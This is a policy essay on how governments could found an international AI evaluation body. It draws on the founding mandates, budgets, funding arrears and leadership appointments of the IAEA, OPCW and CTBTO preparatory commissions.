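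A low threshold also suits evaluation better than verification. Three countries can usefully pool their testers, but their promise not to train dangerous models achieves little if the leading developers are elsewhere. For a similar reason, the test ban treaty cannot take effect without 44 specific states. WAICO can manage with three because its members take on so few obligations. Magliveras notes that if they eventually agreed to leave, they would only need to give a year's notice and pay what they owed.

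### An agency first, its mandate later

Governments created the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before it got its best-known job. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, which are the accounts, cameras and inspections that check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. The agency could take on this job because its statute had left room for it. As Patton, Philippe and Mian explain in *Fit for Purpose* (2019), the statute lets the agency apply safeguards to "any of a State's activities in the field of atomic energy" at that state's request or under an agreement between two or more states.

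When the treaty took effect in 1970, an agency already existed with a governing board, a staff and legal personality, but its procedures for the new task were not ready. On 6 April 1970, soon after the treaty took effect, the board set up a committee to draft them, and a standard text was not agreed until March 1971. A preparatory commission is supposed to do this work in advance. Using an existing agency saves the time needed to build an organisation, but somebody still has to negotiate what its inspectors may do.

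An older agency also brings its habits and hierarchy. Patton and her co-authors looked at whether the IAEA could verify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017. They found that the agency's methods were designed for civilian nuclear material and that it had no systematic procedures for military sites. It shows sensitive information about weapons only to inspectors from the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. These five also dominate its governance, and all of them stayed out of the treaty. The agency might even decline the job, because its board would have to agree to take it.

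The statute's request clause is still the most useful sentence for an AI evaluation body to borrow. The body's founders could give it a mandate to test models by consent, and allow it to verify compliance with any later agreement if the parties ask it to. The clause would create no new duties. Without it, the body might have to amend its founding document before it could accept a verification role, and members would have to repeat their approval procedures.

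However, the US government could read the clause as part of the drift towards global governance that it has already rejected. If the clause applied only to states that had accepted verification in a separate treaty, it would not affect American companies unless the United States joined. That would answer the legal part of the objection, but it may not answer the political part. If the founders have to choose, American participation probably matters more to an evaluation body in its first years than an easier route to powers it might never receive, because the leading American developers have the models it most needs to test.

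### A support unit and a scientific board

For the nuclear ban treaty, Patton and colleagues proposed that the first meeting of the states parties set up two small bodies instead of an agency, and enlarge them when needed. The treaty required its members to designate an authority to verify disarmament if a nuclear-armed state ever joined. But the states that had joined did not have nuclear weapons, so there was nothing to inspect yet, and many of them had little money.

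One possible body is an implementation support unit, which several weapons treaties have. It is an office of a few people who organise meetings, collect states' declarations and deal with other organisations. The other is a scientific and technical advisory board, whose members would work out guidelines and standards for a future inspectorate. The model is the OPCW's board of 25 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and receive no salary from the organisation.

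A small unit is attractive because it costs little. The landmine treaty's unit had a budget of about $490,000 in 2018, most of it for the equivalent of 2.6 full-time staff, and the cluster munitions unit cost about $452,000 in 2017. Two others, inside the UN's disarmament office, cost around $200,000 each. The OPCW pays its board members' travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year, and it has estimated that a working group meeting costs $22,000. A unit like the landmine one, with three working group meetings a year, would therefore cost a little over $550,000, plus the board's annual meeting. By comparison, the article puts the OPCW's annual budget at $75 million and the IAEA's at about $400 million.

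Two more phases would follow. When a nuclear-armed state decided to join, the members would set up a proper organisation to negotiate a disarmament plan with that state and assemble a temporary inspectorate. Once the state had disarmed, the organisation would become permanent and maintain its skills for the next nuclear-armed state to join.

The weak point is the sudden expansion. The article itself cites as a warning UNSCOM, the commission that the UN set up in 1991 to verify the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. UNSCOM had to find qualified people quickly and relied mainly on experts whom governments supplied. The United States used it as cover for surveillance, and some inspectors secretly carried equipment to record Iraqi security communications. A support unit of three people would also be tempted to borrow inspectors from whichever governments had them, and in AI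 those governments would often have a commercial interest in what the inspectors saw.

Still, the proposal fits the countries behind the Call for Control quite well, because they too would be writing rules mainly for technology that others own. The UN's scientific panel on AI already resembles the scientific board, although it has no mandate to draft inspection standards. AI still lacks the office that would turn such expertise into draft procedures and keep them up to date. That office would cost very little, but it would have to ask national institutes to test models because it could not test them itself.

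### Borrowing a legal personality

The evaluation network needed none of these documents, so its members could begin as soon as they agreed to cooperate. An institute can also leave without formal notice. The drawback is that a member, acting under its own law, has to employ any testers, hold any money and sign any confidentiality agreements with developers.

A network can partly solve this problem by finding a host. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties both placed their support units in an expert organisation, the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining. Patton and colleagues report that the centre provides the landmine unit with human resources, financial management, office space and travel services, paid for by Switzerland's regular contribution to the centre. The evaluation network could place a small secretariat in a similar institution and have a few permanent staff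 within months. Developers could then sign with one organisation instead of ten.

If the British institute hosted the secretariat, the staff would work for the British government, and members outside the Five Eyes might hesitate to send them their most sensitive findings. An independent foundation would be more neutral but would lack the immunities of an international organisation. Those immunities would matter little for sharing methods and running joint exercises, but they would become important if the secretariat stored secrets that a court or a government might want.

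### New inspectors or existing ones

Any of these routes can lead to verification later, so the founders should have some idea of who would inspect. During a research sprint in April 2026, two teams studied past practice using an Uppsala University database of arms control agreements, which covers 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance that states agreed on between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-country agreements left inspection to the two countries themselves. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

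The data include 38 mechanisms from agreements among more than two countries. States inspect each other under 20 of them (53 per cent), a body created by the treaty inspects under ten (26 per cent), and an existing outside body inspects under eight (21 per cent). Institutions of either kind therefore carry out inspections under 18 of the 38, or 47 per cent.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked from the same data, explain the difference by the number of states involved. Two governments can arrange mutual visits, but hundreds of such arrangements are hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Institutions are especially common in "challenge" verifications, which respond to one state's suspicion of another. They account for nine of those 13 mechanisms, but only 21 of all 99.

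These figures are a rough guide. The sprint lasted two days, and the teams disagree on whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements or 33. One treaty can contain several mechanisms, so a few large treaties may account for much of the pattern. The data also cover only what states agreed to, not how well it worked. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors point out that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful ally.

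If the first binding AI agreement is between the United States and China, past practice suggests that the two countries would inspect each other. An international body could then offer tested methods and trained people, but its founding document should not assume that it will take part in the inspections. An agreement among more countries would have more reason to use an institution. Among past mechanisms that used one, ten created a new institution and eight used an existing one, which gives no strong reason to prefer either.

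Both teams lean towards a new body anyway. Andersson Sundén and his colleagues want a purpose-built inspectorate, with its institutional design modelled on the OPCW and its technology on the test ban's monitoring network, and they advise against giving the job to the IAEA. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing laboratories under bilateral agreements and prepare an international inspectorate in the meantime. The case for a new body rests less on the counts than on the nature of the work. A chemical weapons inspector mostly has to establish whether a banned substance is present, but an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. No existing inspectorate was built to make that judgement.

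An evaluation body that started now would practise that judgement for years before any treaty depended on it. Negotiators could then assign inspections to this existing body, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters did with the IAEA. They would also have to accept its membership, voting rules and way of handling secrets. If the founding text set a fixed date for reviewing all three, states that were absent at the start could join more easily later.

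## Raising the first budget and getting it paid

Whichever founding document governments choose, the new body will have bills to pay within weeks, usually before its members' parliaments have voted any money for it. At its first session, held over five days in February 1993, the chemical weapons commission adopted a small budget and a scale for sharing the cost. It also had some cash because a few governments had paid early.

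### The first three months

The budget for February to April 1993 was $1,801,397. According to the OPCW's report of the session, $948,330 of this was for conference services and $462,770 for personnel. Travel, transport, security, communications and stationery came to $155,332, and the commission added 15 per cent for contingencies.

Meetings cost so much partly because diplomats at these bodies work in six languages. The test ban commission's three-day opening session in New York in November 1996 had a budget of $140,400. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Adoption of the Provisional Budget for 1996 and 1997* (1997) puts the cost of 100 pages of documents at $100,800, or about $1,000 a page. Machine translation should make this much cheaper for an AI body, although lawyers would still have to check any binding texts.

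The chemical weapons commission split its costs according to the UN scale of assessments, which sets each country's percentage of the UN budget mainly by the size of its economy. The UN shares of the 136 signatories on its list added up to 99.41 per cent, so the commission divided each share by 0.9941 to bring the total to 100 per cent. The United States, with 25 per cent of the UN scale, owed $453,023. Japan owed $225,606 and China only $13,953. The 56 states with the smallest shares owed $181 each, or about $10,000 in total.

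The adjustment was tiny because nearly every large economy had signed. It would be much bigger for a small coalition. If states that together pay 25 per cent of the UN budget founded an AI body, each state's share of the new body's budget would be four times its UN share.

The commission asked its members to pay in full within 30 days of receiving the bill. Governments rarely pay that quickly. In 2026 only 55 countries paid their regular UN dues in full within 30 days (United Nations, 2026).

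The Dutch government, as host, had therefore opened a trust fund for the commission. By the first session it held $1,133,730, or 63 per cent of the three-month budget. The United States had paid in $500,000 and Australia $417,880, about fifteen times its assessed share. Sweden, Finland, New Zealand, Bulgaria and Denmark had provided the rest. Norway had sent a further $42,904 to the UN in December 1992, before the treaty opened for signature. During the session Germany, France and Spain announced another $650,000 and Britain £130,000. With those pledges, the commission could have paid for its first three months without any assessed contributions.

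Early payments can be advances on future contributions rather than gifts. The test ban commission decided to deduct any advances for start-up costs from what the same states later owed. A finance ministry can approve an advance more easily than a gift, since it is paying an expected bill early. The chemical weapons commission's final list of voluntary contributions leaves out the 1993 payments, which suggests that it treated them similarly.

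It also used the UN's financial regulations until it could write its own. This saved months of negotiation before it could lawfully make payments, and an AI body could do the same.

### What the host pays for

A host country can cover the cost of office space, the largest fixed cost after salaries. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997), the Dutch provided a 3,300-square-metre office building in The Hague for free, including energy and maintenance. They also provided conference rooms, although the commission paid 250,000 Dutch guilders towards renovating one of the halls.

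The offer of free office furniture and equipment for five years required the commission to buy all its office supplies and service contracts, at normal prices, from a single supplier chosen by The Hague. The supplier kept ownership of the furniture. This was harmless enough for desks and paper, but an AI evaluation body would need computing power and secure networks. If the host chose the company that ran them, developers might reasonably worry about who could see their unreleased models. The founders should accept the building and buy the computing themselves.

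Even free or cheap premises need money spent on them. The chemical weapons commission paid about Dfl 1.3 million to fit out its leased laboratory and equipment store. The test ban commission adopted its agreement with the Austrian government on the day it first met. It then authorised up to 20 million Austrian schillings (about $1.9 million) for work on the offices of its data centre in Vienna, according to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of the First Session of the Preparatory Commission* (1997).

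### Four years of bills in The Hague

The chemical weapons commission split its budget into two parts. Part I paid for continuing work from 1993 onwards, and Part II for the rapid expansion that began with the 65th ratification. Part I totalled Dfl 115.5 million, or about $65 million at the exchange rate in the first budget. The table shows each budget and what members still owed on it on 15 April 1997, two weeks before entry into force. The 1993 debt was in dollars and is converted here at the same rate.

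| Budget | Amount (Dfl million) | Still owed (Dfl million) | Share unpaid | States owing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 2% | 51 |
| 1994, Part I | 34.4 | 1.1 | 3% | 68 |
| 1995, Part I | 27.3 | 0.8 | 3% | 77 |
| 1996, Part I | 24.9 | 1.1 | 4% | 85 |
| 1996, Part II | 30.4 | 11.25 | 37% | 97 |
| 1997, Part I (to one month after entry into force) | 13.2 | 4.2 | 32% | 116 |

Between 51 and 85 states owed something for each of the first four years, but together they owed only about 3 per cent of the money due. Many of these debts must have been very small, and a government with a bill of a few hundred dollars may not have got round to paying it.

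Part II was a more serious problem. It added Dfl 30.4 million to Part I for about six months, more than tripling the monthly budget. Ninety-seven states had not paid in full, leaving Dfl 11.25 million outstanding. Some large contributors must have been among them, because on the 1993 scale the 97 smallest contributors together owed less than 5 per cent of the budget.

The timing probably contributed. Governments plan their spending a year or more ahead, but the Part II bill fell due when a 65th country happened to ratify, at the end of October, so members were poorly prepared to pay when the commission's need was most urgent. An AI body that expects a sudden expansion could ask members to deposit part of the money in advance, in an account it may not use until the expansion begins.

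### What the test ban commission costs

The test ban commission agreed on a much larger first budget of $27,458,327 for the period from 12 March to the end of 1997, including $12.56 million for verification (United Nations, 1997). Most of the verification money went to monitoring stations, and $4.35 million to the data centre that would analyse their signals.

It could buy equipment so early because the treaty listed the stations and scientists had already been voluntarily running a prototype data centre and an international trial of the methods. The signatories of a future AI agreement would spend more of their first year deciding what to buy, unless national institutes had already tested the tools together.

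The commission's yearly budgets since then appear in CTBTO announcements, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2001) and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Budget ($ million) | Share for verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 (from 12 March) | 27.5 | 46% |
| 1999 | 74.7 | 79% |
| 2000 | 79.9 | 80% |
| 2001 | 83.5 | About 80% |
| 2025 | 139.3 | 67% of staff |
| 2026 | 139.3 | Breakdown not listed |

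The last two totals count one euro as one dollar, the rate the commission uses in its budget. The commission collects dues in both currencies to protect itself against exchange-rate changes.

When its members adopted the 2000 budget, the CTBTO (1999) announced that half would go to building or upgrading stations. But budgeted work does not always get done. The commission spent only $32.8 million in 1998 because station projects were late, according to *Expenditure by Other Verification Agencies*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). Spending rose to $69.9 million in 1999.

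The commission's experts saw early on that running the system would soon cost more than building it. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) estimated the remaining investment at $130 million to $140 million, running costs at $50 million a year, and verification staff at another $30 million to $40 million a year. At that rate, operating costs would exceed the remaining investment in less than two years. American prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the present budget, which also covers administration, is no higher in real terms than the forecast.

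Running costs would probably dominate an AI body's budget even sooner, because it would build few physical installations for evaluation but would have to keep paying for testers, computing and new tests as models changed. It would therefore need continuing funding even if it received a large donation at launch.

Members of the test ban commission have also decided not to raise its budget for 2026 and 2027, even to match inflation. The European Union has expressed concern about how this will affect the staff's ability to carry out their plans. Meanwhile, the oldest stations need replacing, and part of the money for that comes from a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023. The surplus would have gone back to the members, but they let the commission keep $12.4 million of it, including $9.9 million to help maintain the network.

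### When a large contributor does not pay

In May 2007 the United States owed the test ban commission $38 million and lost its vote. Its share was nearly a quarter of the commission's $100 million yearly budget. The Washington Times (2007) reported that officials in Vienna warned they could not complete the monitoring network without the money and feared that other countries might also start withholding their dues.

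The penalty had some effect, but it didn't last. The United States regained its vote around the beginning of October 2007 after paying an extra $3.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The commission suspended the vote again on 1 January 2008. The United States paid $23.8 million on 25 February and regained its vote, but lost it for a third time on 1 January 2009.

The February payment equalled the sum Congress had appropriated for the year, so the American budget process probably explains its timing better than the penalty does. The diplomats who agree to a budget in Vienna do not control the money at home. In May 2000, for example, a Senate committee proposed $15 million for the commission after the Clinton administration had asked for $21.5 million, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Committee Proposes Cut to CTBTO Funding Request* (2000). Governments may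 also care little about losing their vote in a body that is supposed to decide by consensus.

By the end of 2025, the test ban commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full.

Permanent organisations with treaties in force also struggle to get their budgets paid. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of $91 million, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share. The organisation had used up an €8 million reserve, and its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared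 chemical weapons. Voluntary contributions pay for part of that work but could not sustain it alone.

A year earlier, OPCW member states had formally recognised that late payments harm the organisation's operations (OPCW, 2025). In a separate decision on the OPCW's scale of assessments for 2026, which still follows the UN's, they called on every government to pay in full and on time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency depends even more heavily on two countries. The United States and China owe 45 per cent of its budget between them and have both increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's director-general warned that it could not meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. Members can lose their vote there too, but only after more than two years of arrears.

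Assessed contributions give a body less independence than their name suggests. A state can obstruct an unwelcome inspection or test without a veto by delaying a large payment, which leaves managers to cut their own programme. There is no evidence that the United States withheld its OPCW dues for this reason, but the effect on the inspectors is the same. Salaries and rent are hard to cut within a year, so late payment mainly cuts into travel, equipment and training, which are large expenses for a preparatory body.

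A reserve helps if it is big enough. The OPCW's €8 million reserve was less than half of one year's American dues. Founders of an AI body could set the reserve at one year's dues from the largest contributor and fill it from the first payments, before they hire the full staff. Governments may dislike lending money that sits idle, but raising it later, during a shortage, would be harder.

### Where an AI body could find its money

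How much money an AI organisation needs depends on its job. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) derives cost ranges from the budgets of 20 international organisations. A body that summarises scientific knowledge might cost $5 million to $50 million a year, and one that enforces standards $50 million to $500 million. Joint research would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. An evaluation body without enforcement powers does not quite fit any of these categories, but it would probably be closer to the first two than to the third.

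Curl thinks that assessed dues should pay for the core work, and that the body should be able to continue it if every voluntary donor withdrew. He would also link each member's share to how much it benefits. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges by the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by a country's share of trade. For AI, the equivalent might be the computing power in a country's data centres. That seems fair, but it would make the body more dependent on the United States, whose recent payment record is poor. Capping any one member's share would reduce this risk but raise the other members' dues.

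A body without the two largest payers would avoid their arrears but would have to replace their contributions. Based on the International Atomic Energy Agency's figures, the other members would each have to pay about 80 per cent more to keep the budget the same.

Curl wants penalties for members that don't pay, with some allowance for those that can't. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not afford both its own research institutes and its fees to CERN, the European physics laboratory, so CERN temporarily suspended the fees and kept Greece as a member. An AI body could penalise members that refuse to pay by withholding its reports, model evaluations or computing resources. Curl also mentions withholding emergency assistance. That seems a poor choice, and less safe than withholding routine reports, because a country that gets no help with a dangerous AI incident may let it spread to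 others.

Voluntary money arrives faster than assessed dues, and a coalition without a treaty may have little else at first. Voluntary contributions were a small part of the chemical weapons commission's later finances. The gifts and participation fees on its final list total about Dfl 640,000 plus £60,000 from Britain, less than 1 per cent of the two parts of the budget. Most paid for seminars and help to national authorities. The test ban commission relies more on gifts, and thirteen states gave it money or help in kind in 2025.

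Other organisations also rely on voluntary contributions, which make up over 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget. Curl reports that some observers suspected the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. An AI evaluator would face similar pressure when publishing a bad result about a model from a donor's country. Founders who have to start with voluntary money could reduce this pressure by asking for several years' funding upfront, so that a donor could not respond to a single report by withholding its next payment.

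Gifts of equipment need similar care. The chemical weapons commission accepted an analytical database from Finland and computers and software for planning inspections from the United States. The American system was to be part of the secure network that protected confidential data. France's atomic energy commission has given the CTBTO software that checks the quality of data from its monitoring stations. Gifts like these save years of development, but other members may suspect that they contain a backdoor. An AI body should have independent experts examine donated testing software before anyone uses it on a confidential model.

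Fees are the remaining public source of income. States already reimburse the OPCW for some inspections on their territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies, covers about a fifth of its budget by charging for filings and publications. Curl suggests that AI companies could pay for audits. A fee of around $200,000 from each of the roughly 45 companies able to build their own large models would raise $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million.

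That income depends on national laws that require the audits. Until such laws exist, a company can decline the audits, so the fees are effectively voluntary contributions. The fees could pay for extra tests, but the founders should not count on them for salaries.

WAICO's founding agreement allows for almost all of these sources. According to Magliveras, Article 9 provides for annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed. He finds it unclear why the founders chose this model. The council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also earn money from cooperative projects and accept contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The council has not settled the details, so governments cannot yet work out from the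 agreement what membership will cost.

### Money from AI companies

Companies could fund an evaluation body more easily than most governments can, and they also have the models it needs to test. But company funding creates a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to avoid results that might end the payments. The developer can influence the evaluator without asking for a favourable report. It can pay only for tests of dangers that its models handle well, or stop paying after a year of unfavourable results.

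Outside contributions to WAICO need the council's approval and may not prejudice, restrict, distort or alter its purposes or functions. This rule would exclude a gift with openly improper terms. It is weaker against gradual dependence, because each gift may look harmless by itself and the council that judges it also needs the money.

Curl recommends more specific rules, which the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for voluntary contributions in general. Each project should have a minimum number of donors, and no donor should provide more than a fixed percentage of a programme's budget. The organisation should decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. For example, it might let a donor to a health programme restrict its money to vaccines, but not to vaccines made in the donor's own country. An AI body could likewise let a company fund work on cyberattacks in general, but not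 the testing of a particular rival.

The founding text should limit the share of the budget that comes from AI companies as a group, as well as the share from each donor, because the industry has so few leading companies. If each could provide up to 10 per cent, five of them could supply half the budget, and they may all want the same thing from the evaluator, such as a lenient standard. Compulsory fees could be exempt if the members set the rate, every developer above a certain size had to pay, and the fee did not depend on test results.

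Free model access and free computing power should count towards the limit at their market price. Otherwise, an evaluator could refuse a company's money and still depend on that company. The evaluator would often have to accept free access anyway, because nobody else can supply a closed model. But it could pay the normal price where there is one, and disclose what it received free whenever it reported on that company's models.

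## Appointing the head and senior staff

Governments can agree on the size of a budget and still refuse to pass it until they know whose nationals will get the senior jobs. The test ban commission lost more than three months to such a dispute in the winter of 1996–97. The chemical weapons commission, which had a very similar founding text, appointed its head within four days.

### Four days in The Hague

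The chemical weapons commission opened its first session on 8 February 1993, with 92 of the 137 signatories taking part. They elected a Nigerian ambassador, E. Azikiwe, as chairman for six months. He consulted the coordinators of the regional groups, the blocs through which UN members usually share out posts, and then read out a statement of what they had agreed, which the OPCW's report of the session reproduces.

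The bargain covered several positions at once. The chairmanship would rotate, and each of the five regional groups would put forward a vice-chairman. The first five came from Chile, Hungary, Iran, Tunisia and the United States. Developing countries also received a promise. If the executive secretary was "indeed" to come from a developed country, the first director-general of the permanent organisation should come from a developing one. The word "indeed" suggests that delegates already expected Ian Kenyon, who was British. The promise cost the developed countries nothing that week, and it concerned the more powerful of the two jobs. (The first director-general was a Brazilian.)

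The commission then created the secretariat and, on 11 February, appointed Kenyon. He told the delegates how he meant to fill the six posts directly below him. He wanted to immediately appoint an Australian as head of verification, an American as head of administration and a Peruvian as legal adviser. A Russian would become head of external relations around the time of the second session in April. Kenyon would look for an African to run technical cooperation. China, India and Pakistan had each proposed a candidate for deputy executive secretary, and he would choose among the three later.

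Leaving the deputy's post open was probably sensible, because a choice that week would have disappointed two large countries just when Kenyon needed everyone's agreement. He also counted the chairmen of the two working groups, a Colombian and a Pole, in the regional balance, which gave him eight positions to distribute instead of six.

### Kenyon's terms and powers

Kenyon's first appointment ran for 24 months and would then renew for 12 months at a time unless the commission decided otherwise. Because the commission worked by consensus, this default meant that a government that disliked his decisions could not end his appointment simply by withholding its agreement to a renewal.

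His job would end in any case 30 days after the director-general of the permanent organisation took up the post, which allowed the two to overlap. He could resign with three months' notice. The commission paid him what the UN would pay an assistant secretary-general in The Hague.

The commission also shared the power to hire with Kenyon. He recommended people for posts at grade D-1 and above, the UN's director grades, and the commission approved them. He appointed everyone else himself and only had to keep the commission informed. Governments therefore bargained over half a dozen posts in a secretariat that would soon have more than a hundred.

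Under the treaty, both kinds of appointment had to put efficiency, competence and integrity first, and the secretariat should also recruit from as many regions as possible. In practice, nationality narrowed the choice for most of the top posts before anyone compared candidates. Kenyon described all three proposed deputies as excellent, but a better-qualified Brazilian would have had little chance.

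### Three days in New York

The test ban commission first met from 20 to 22 November 1996. Despite months of preparation, the session ended without a head, a secretariat or a start-up budget in place. Diplomats had been negotiating the commission's founding text since January, and Canada had been coordinating the session's documents since mid-September. The only candidate for executive secretary was Wolfgang Hoffmann, a German ambassador who had chaired a working group in the treaty negotiations.

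*First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. Hoffmann was unopposed for the top post, but there was trouble over the posts below his. A country had bid to head each of the five planned divisions: the United States for administration, Japan for legal affairs and external relations, Russia for on-site inspections, Egypt for the data centre and Mexico for the monitoring stations. Countries had also bid for the other three to five senior posts in each division.

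Russia and France wanted the commission to confirm the national allocation of posts as part of the structure, even where no candidate had come forward. Russia would not accept Hoffmann or the budget, even provisionally, without explicit agreement on the posts. This was rational, because once the commission had a head and some money, the other members would have had less reason to agree to the division Russia wanted.

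Brazil and others wanted to approve only Hoffmann's appointment, the reduced budget and an outline of the structure, and to review all three after four months. They complained that the leading states had made private deals and now expected the commission to approve them without question. Brazil already felt excluded from the deals behind the treaty's final draft. It also thought the verification system was too elaborate, since every member would pay for it only to check that a few nuclear powers were not testing.

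The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, found a compromise that Russia and Brazil grudgingly accepted. Iran then blocked it, with no time left for more talks. The Iranian delegation had no instructions to agree. Iran wanted six divisions, with a senior post for each region, which the United States and others refused.

The list of bids makes Iran's demand look less arbitrary. The test ban treaty divides the world into six regions. Hoffmann and the American candidate both came from the same one, North America and Western Europe, while Japan, Russia, Egypt and Mexico belonged to four others. Iran's region, the Middle East and South Asia, was the only one with no bid. It was also the only one without a vice-chairman. Its members had trouble meeting as a group because some refused to accept Israel.

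Some delegates tried to save part of the plan by appointing Hoffmann with only enough money for administrative and clerical staff. Others refused even that because they were still unhappy about how the chemical weapons secretariat was created. Johnson does not say exactly what they resented. The speed of the 1993 deal may have been part of it, since a deal between a chairman and a few regional coordinators excludes most governments.

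There was also little pressure to finish. India had refused to sign the treaty, so many delegates expected it to take years to enter into force, and several asked why they needed to hurry. Some saw the delay as a way to save money. An AI body would have a stronger reason to hurry because models change quickly, but a government that didn't want the body to succeed could use the same tactics.

### What changed by March

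The commission met again in Geneva on 3 March 1997, and that day it appointed Hoffmann for 24 months and established the secretariat. It finished the session four days early. *CTBT Moves to Vienna* (Johnson 1997) credits this to weeks of intensive private consultations and Selebi's skill in forging an agreement.

The new directors had the same nationalities that had caused the trouble in November. Russia got its division, and Iran did not get a sixth one. The agreement, however, took a different form. According to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's report, members were to read the decision together with an organisation chart and a list of the D-1 candidates with short biographies, which confirmed the understandings behind the decision. The report also records that all senior management posts would rotate among the signatories.

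This gave Russia its explicit confirmation, and governments that had objected to approving a blank allocation could see who the people were. Rotation prevented any country from holding a division permanently. Bangladesh became vice-chairman for the Middle East and South Asia, although Iran recorded a reservation about the region itself. Iran and France still had serious reservations about the new organisation but let it go ahead. France had submitted a paper on evaluation within the secretariat, and may have found the outcome easier to accept because the final structure included a team to evaluate the verification regime.

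The table compares the senior posts in the two secretariats.

| Area | Chemical weapons, February 1993 | Nuclear test ban, March 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive secretary | Britain | Germany |
| Deputy | China, India or Pakistan | Not among the posts announced |
| Administration | United States | United States |
| Legal affairs | Peru | Japan |
| External relations | Russia | Japan (same post as legal affairs) |
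| Verification | Australia | Mexico (monitoring stations), Egypt (data centre), Russia (on-site inspections) |
| Technical or international cooperation | An African candidate | Japan (same post as legal affairs) |

Neither commission managed to follow Brazil's idea of appointing the head alone, which is attractive because it leaves the head free to look for the best directors. Both appointed a head only once members had at least a rough understanding about the posts below. The founders of an AI body should therefore expect to negotiate the head and those posts as a package, preferably before the first session rather than during it.

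They could still keep the budget out of the package. The test ban signatories adopted their founding resolution by consensus on 19 November, the day before the failed session began. If that resolution had included a budget for the first four months, Russia could not have held it up three days later. Russia might have raised its demand earlier and delayed the resolution. But a country that blocks the creation of an organisation over one directorship has to defend that in public, which is harder than holding up an item on a long agenda.

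The delay did little visible damage to the test ban commission. By March 1998 its secretariat had 110 staff from 45 countries, and members had paid nearly 94 per cent of their contributions for 1997, according to CTBTO's *PTS reviews first year of operations* (1998). The commission had time to catch up because the treaty it was preparing for is still not in force. An AI evaluation body might not have that time.

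### An interim job that became permanent

The February 1997 draft of Hoffmann's terms, CTBTO's *Nombramiento del Secretario Ejecutivo* (1997), has the same 24-month term, 12-month renewals and notice period as Kenyon's. It has no clause ending the job when a director-general takes office. No director-general has ever taken office, so the interim post has become a long-term one. Hoffmann stayed until 2005. His successor, Tibor Tóth, who had chaired the working group on budget and administration in 1997, stayed until 2013, and Lassina Zerbo then served until 2021.

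In 2020 Zerbo wanted a third term as executive secretary. The treaty limits the director-general to two terms, but that limit does not formally apply to the executive secretary. The Strategist's *Choosing the next overseer of the nuclear-test-ban treaty* argued that the commission should respect it anyway, to protect the integrity of the office. Both The Strategist and the challenger, Robert Floyd, are Australian, but the argument holds whoever the candidates are. A head who can stay indefinitely has more reason to please the governments that decide on renewal, and staff have more reason to please the head.

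The contest ended the commission's habit of choosing by consensus. In October 2020 members decided by a two-thirds majority, for the first time in the commission's 24 years, whether countries with unpaid dues could vote in the election, according to PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020). This is a bad question to settle during a campaign, because each side can work out which answer helps its candidate.

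The election failed by one vote that December. *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader* (Kimball, 2021) reports that Floyd won 91 votes in the fifth round, with 46 against and three abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so he needed 92 of the remaining 137 votes for a two-thirds majority. Zerbo did not win even a simple majority.

The chair reopened nominations until 5 February 2021, and both men stood again. A new chair, Ivo Šrámek of the Czech Republic, held intensive talks to find a consensus candidate, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO*. The commission voted again in May, and Floyd won by 96 votes to 48 with two abstentions (The New Daily, *Australian, Dr Robert Floyd, elected to lead nuclear test-ban body*, 2021). That was exactly the two thirds he needed, so he would have lost again if one supporter had abstained. Members reappointed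 him in November 2024 without a comparable contest.

The 2020 dispute lasted about ten months, but Zerbo stayed in office and monitoring continued. A new body would have no incumbent to stay on. Its founding document could let the chair name an acting head for up to six months if the members fail to elect one. It could instead lower the voting threshold after several failed rounds, but a head elected with 55 per cent of the votes may have little support among the members who pay most of the budget. The founders should also write down in advance which members lose their vote because of arrears.

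They also have to decide whether the interim head may compete for the permanent job. The 1993 understanding ruled Kenyon out because he came from Britain, a developed country. He therefore had no reason to favour governments whose votes he might otherwise have needed. But it also meant that the permanent organisation had to start under someone new, although Kenyon had spent four years preparing it.

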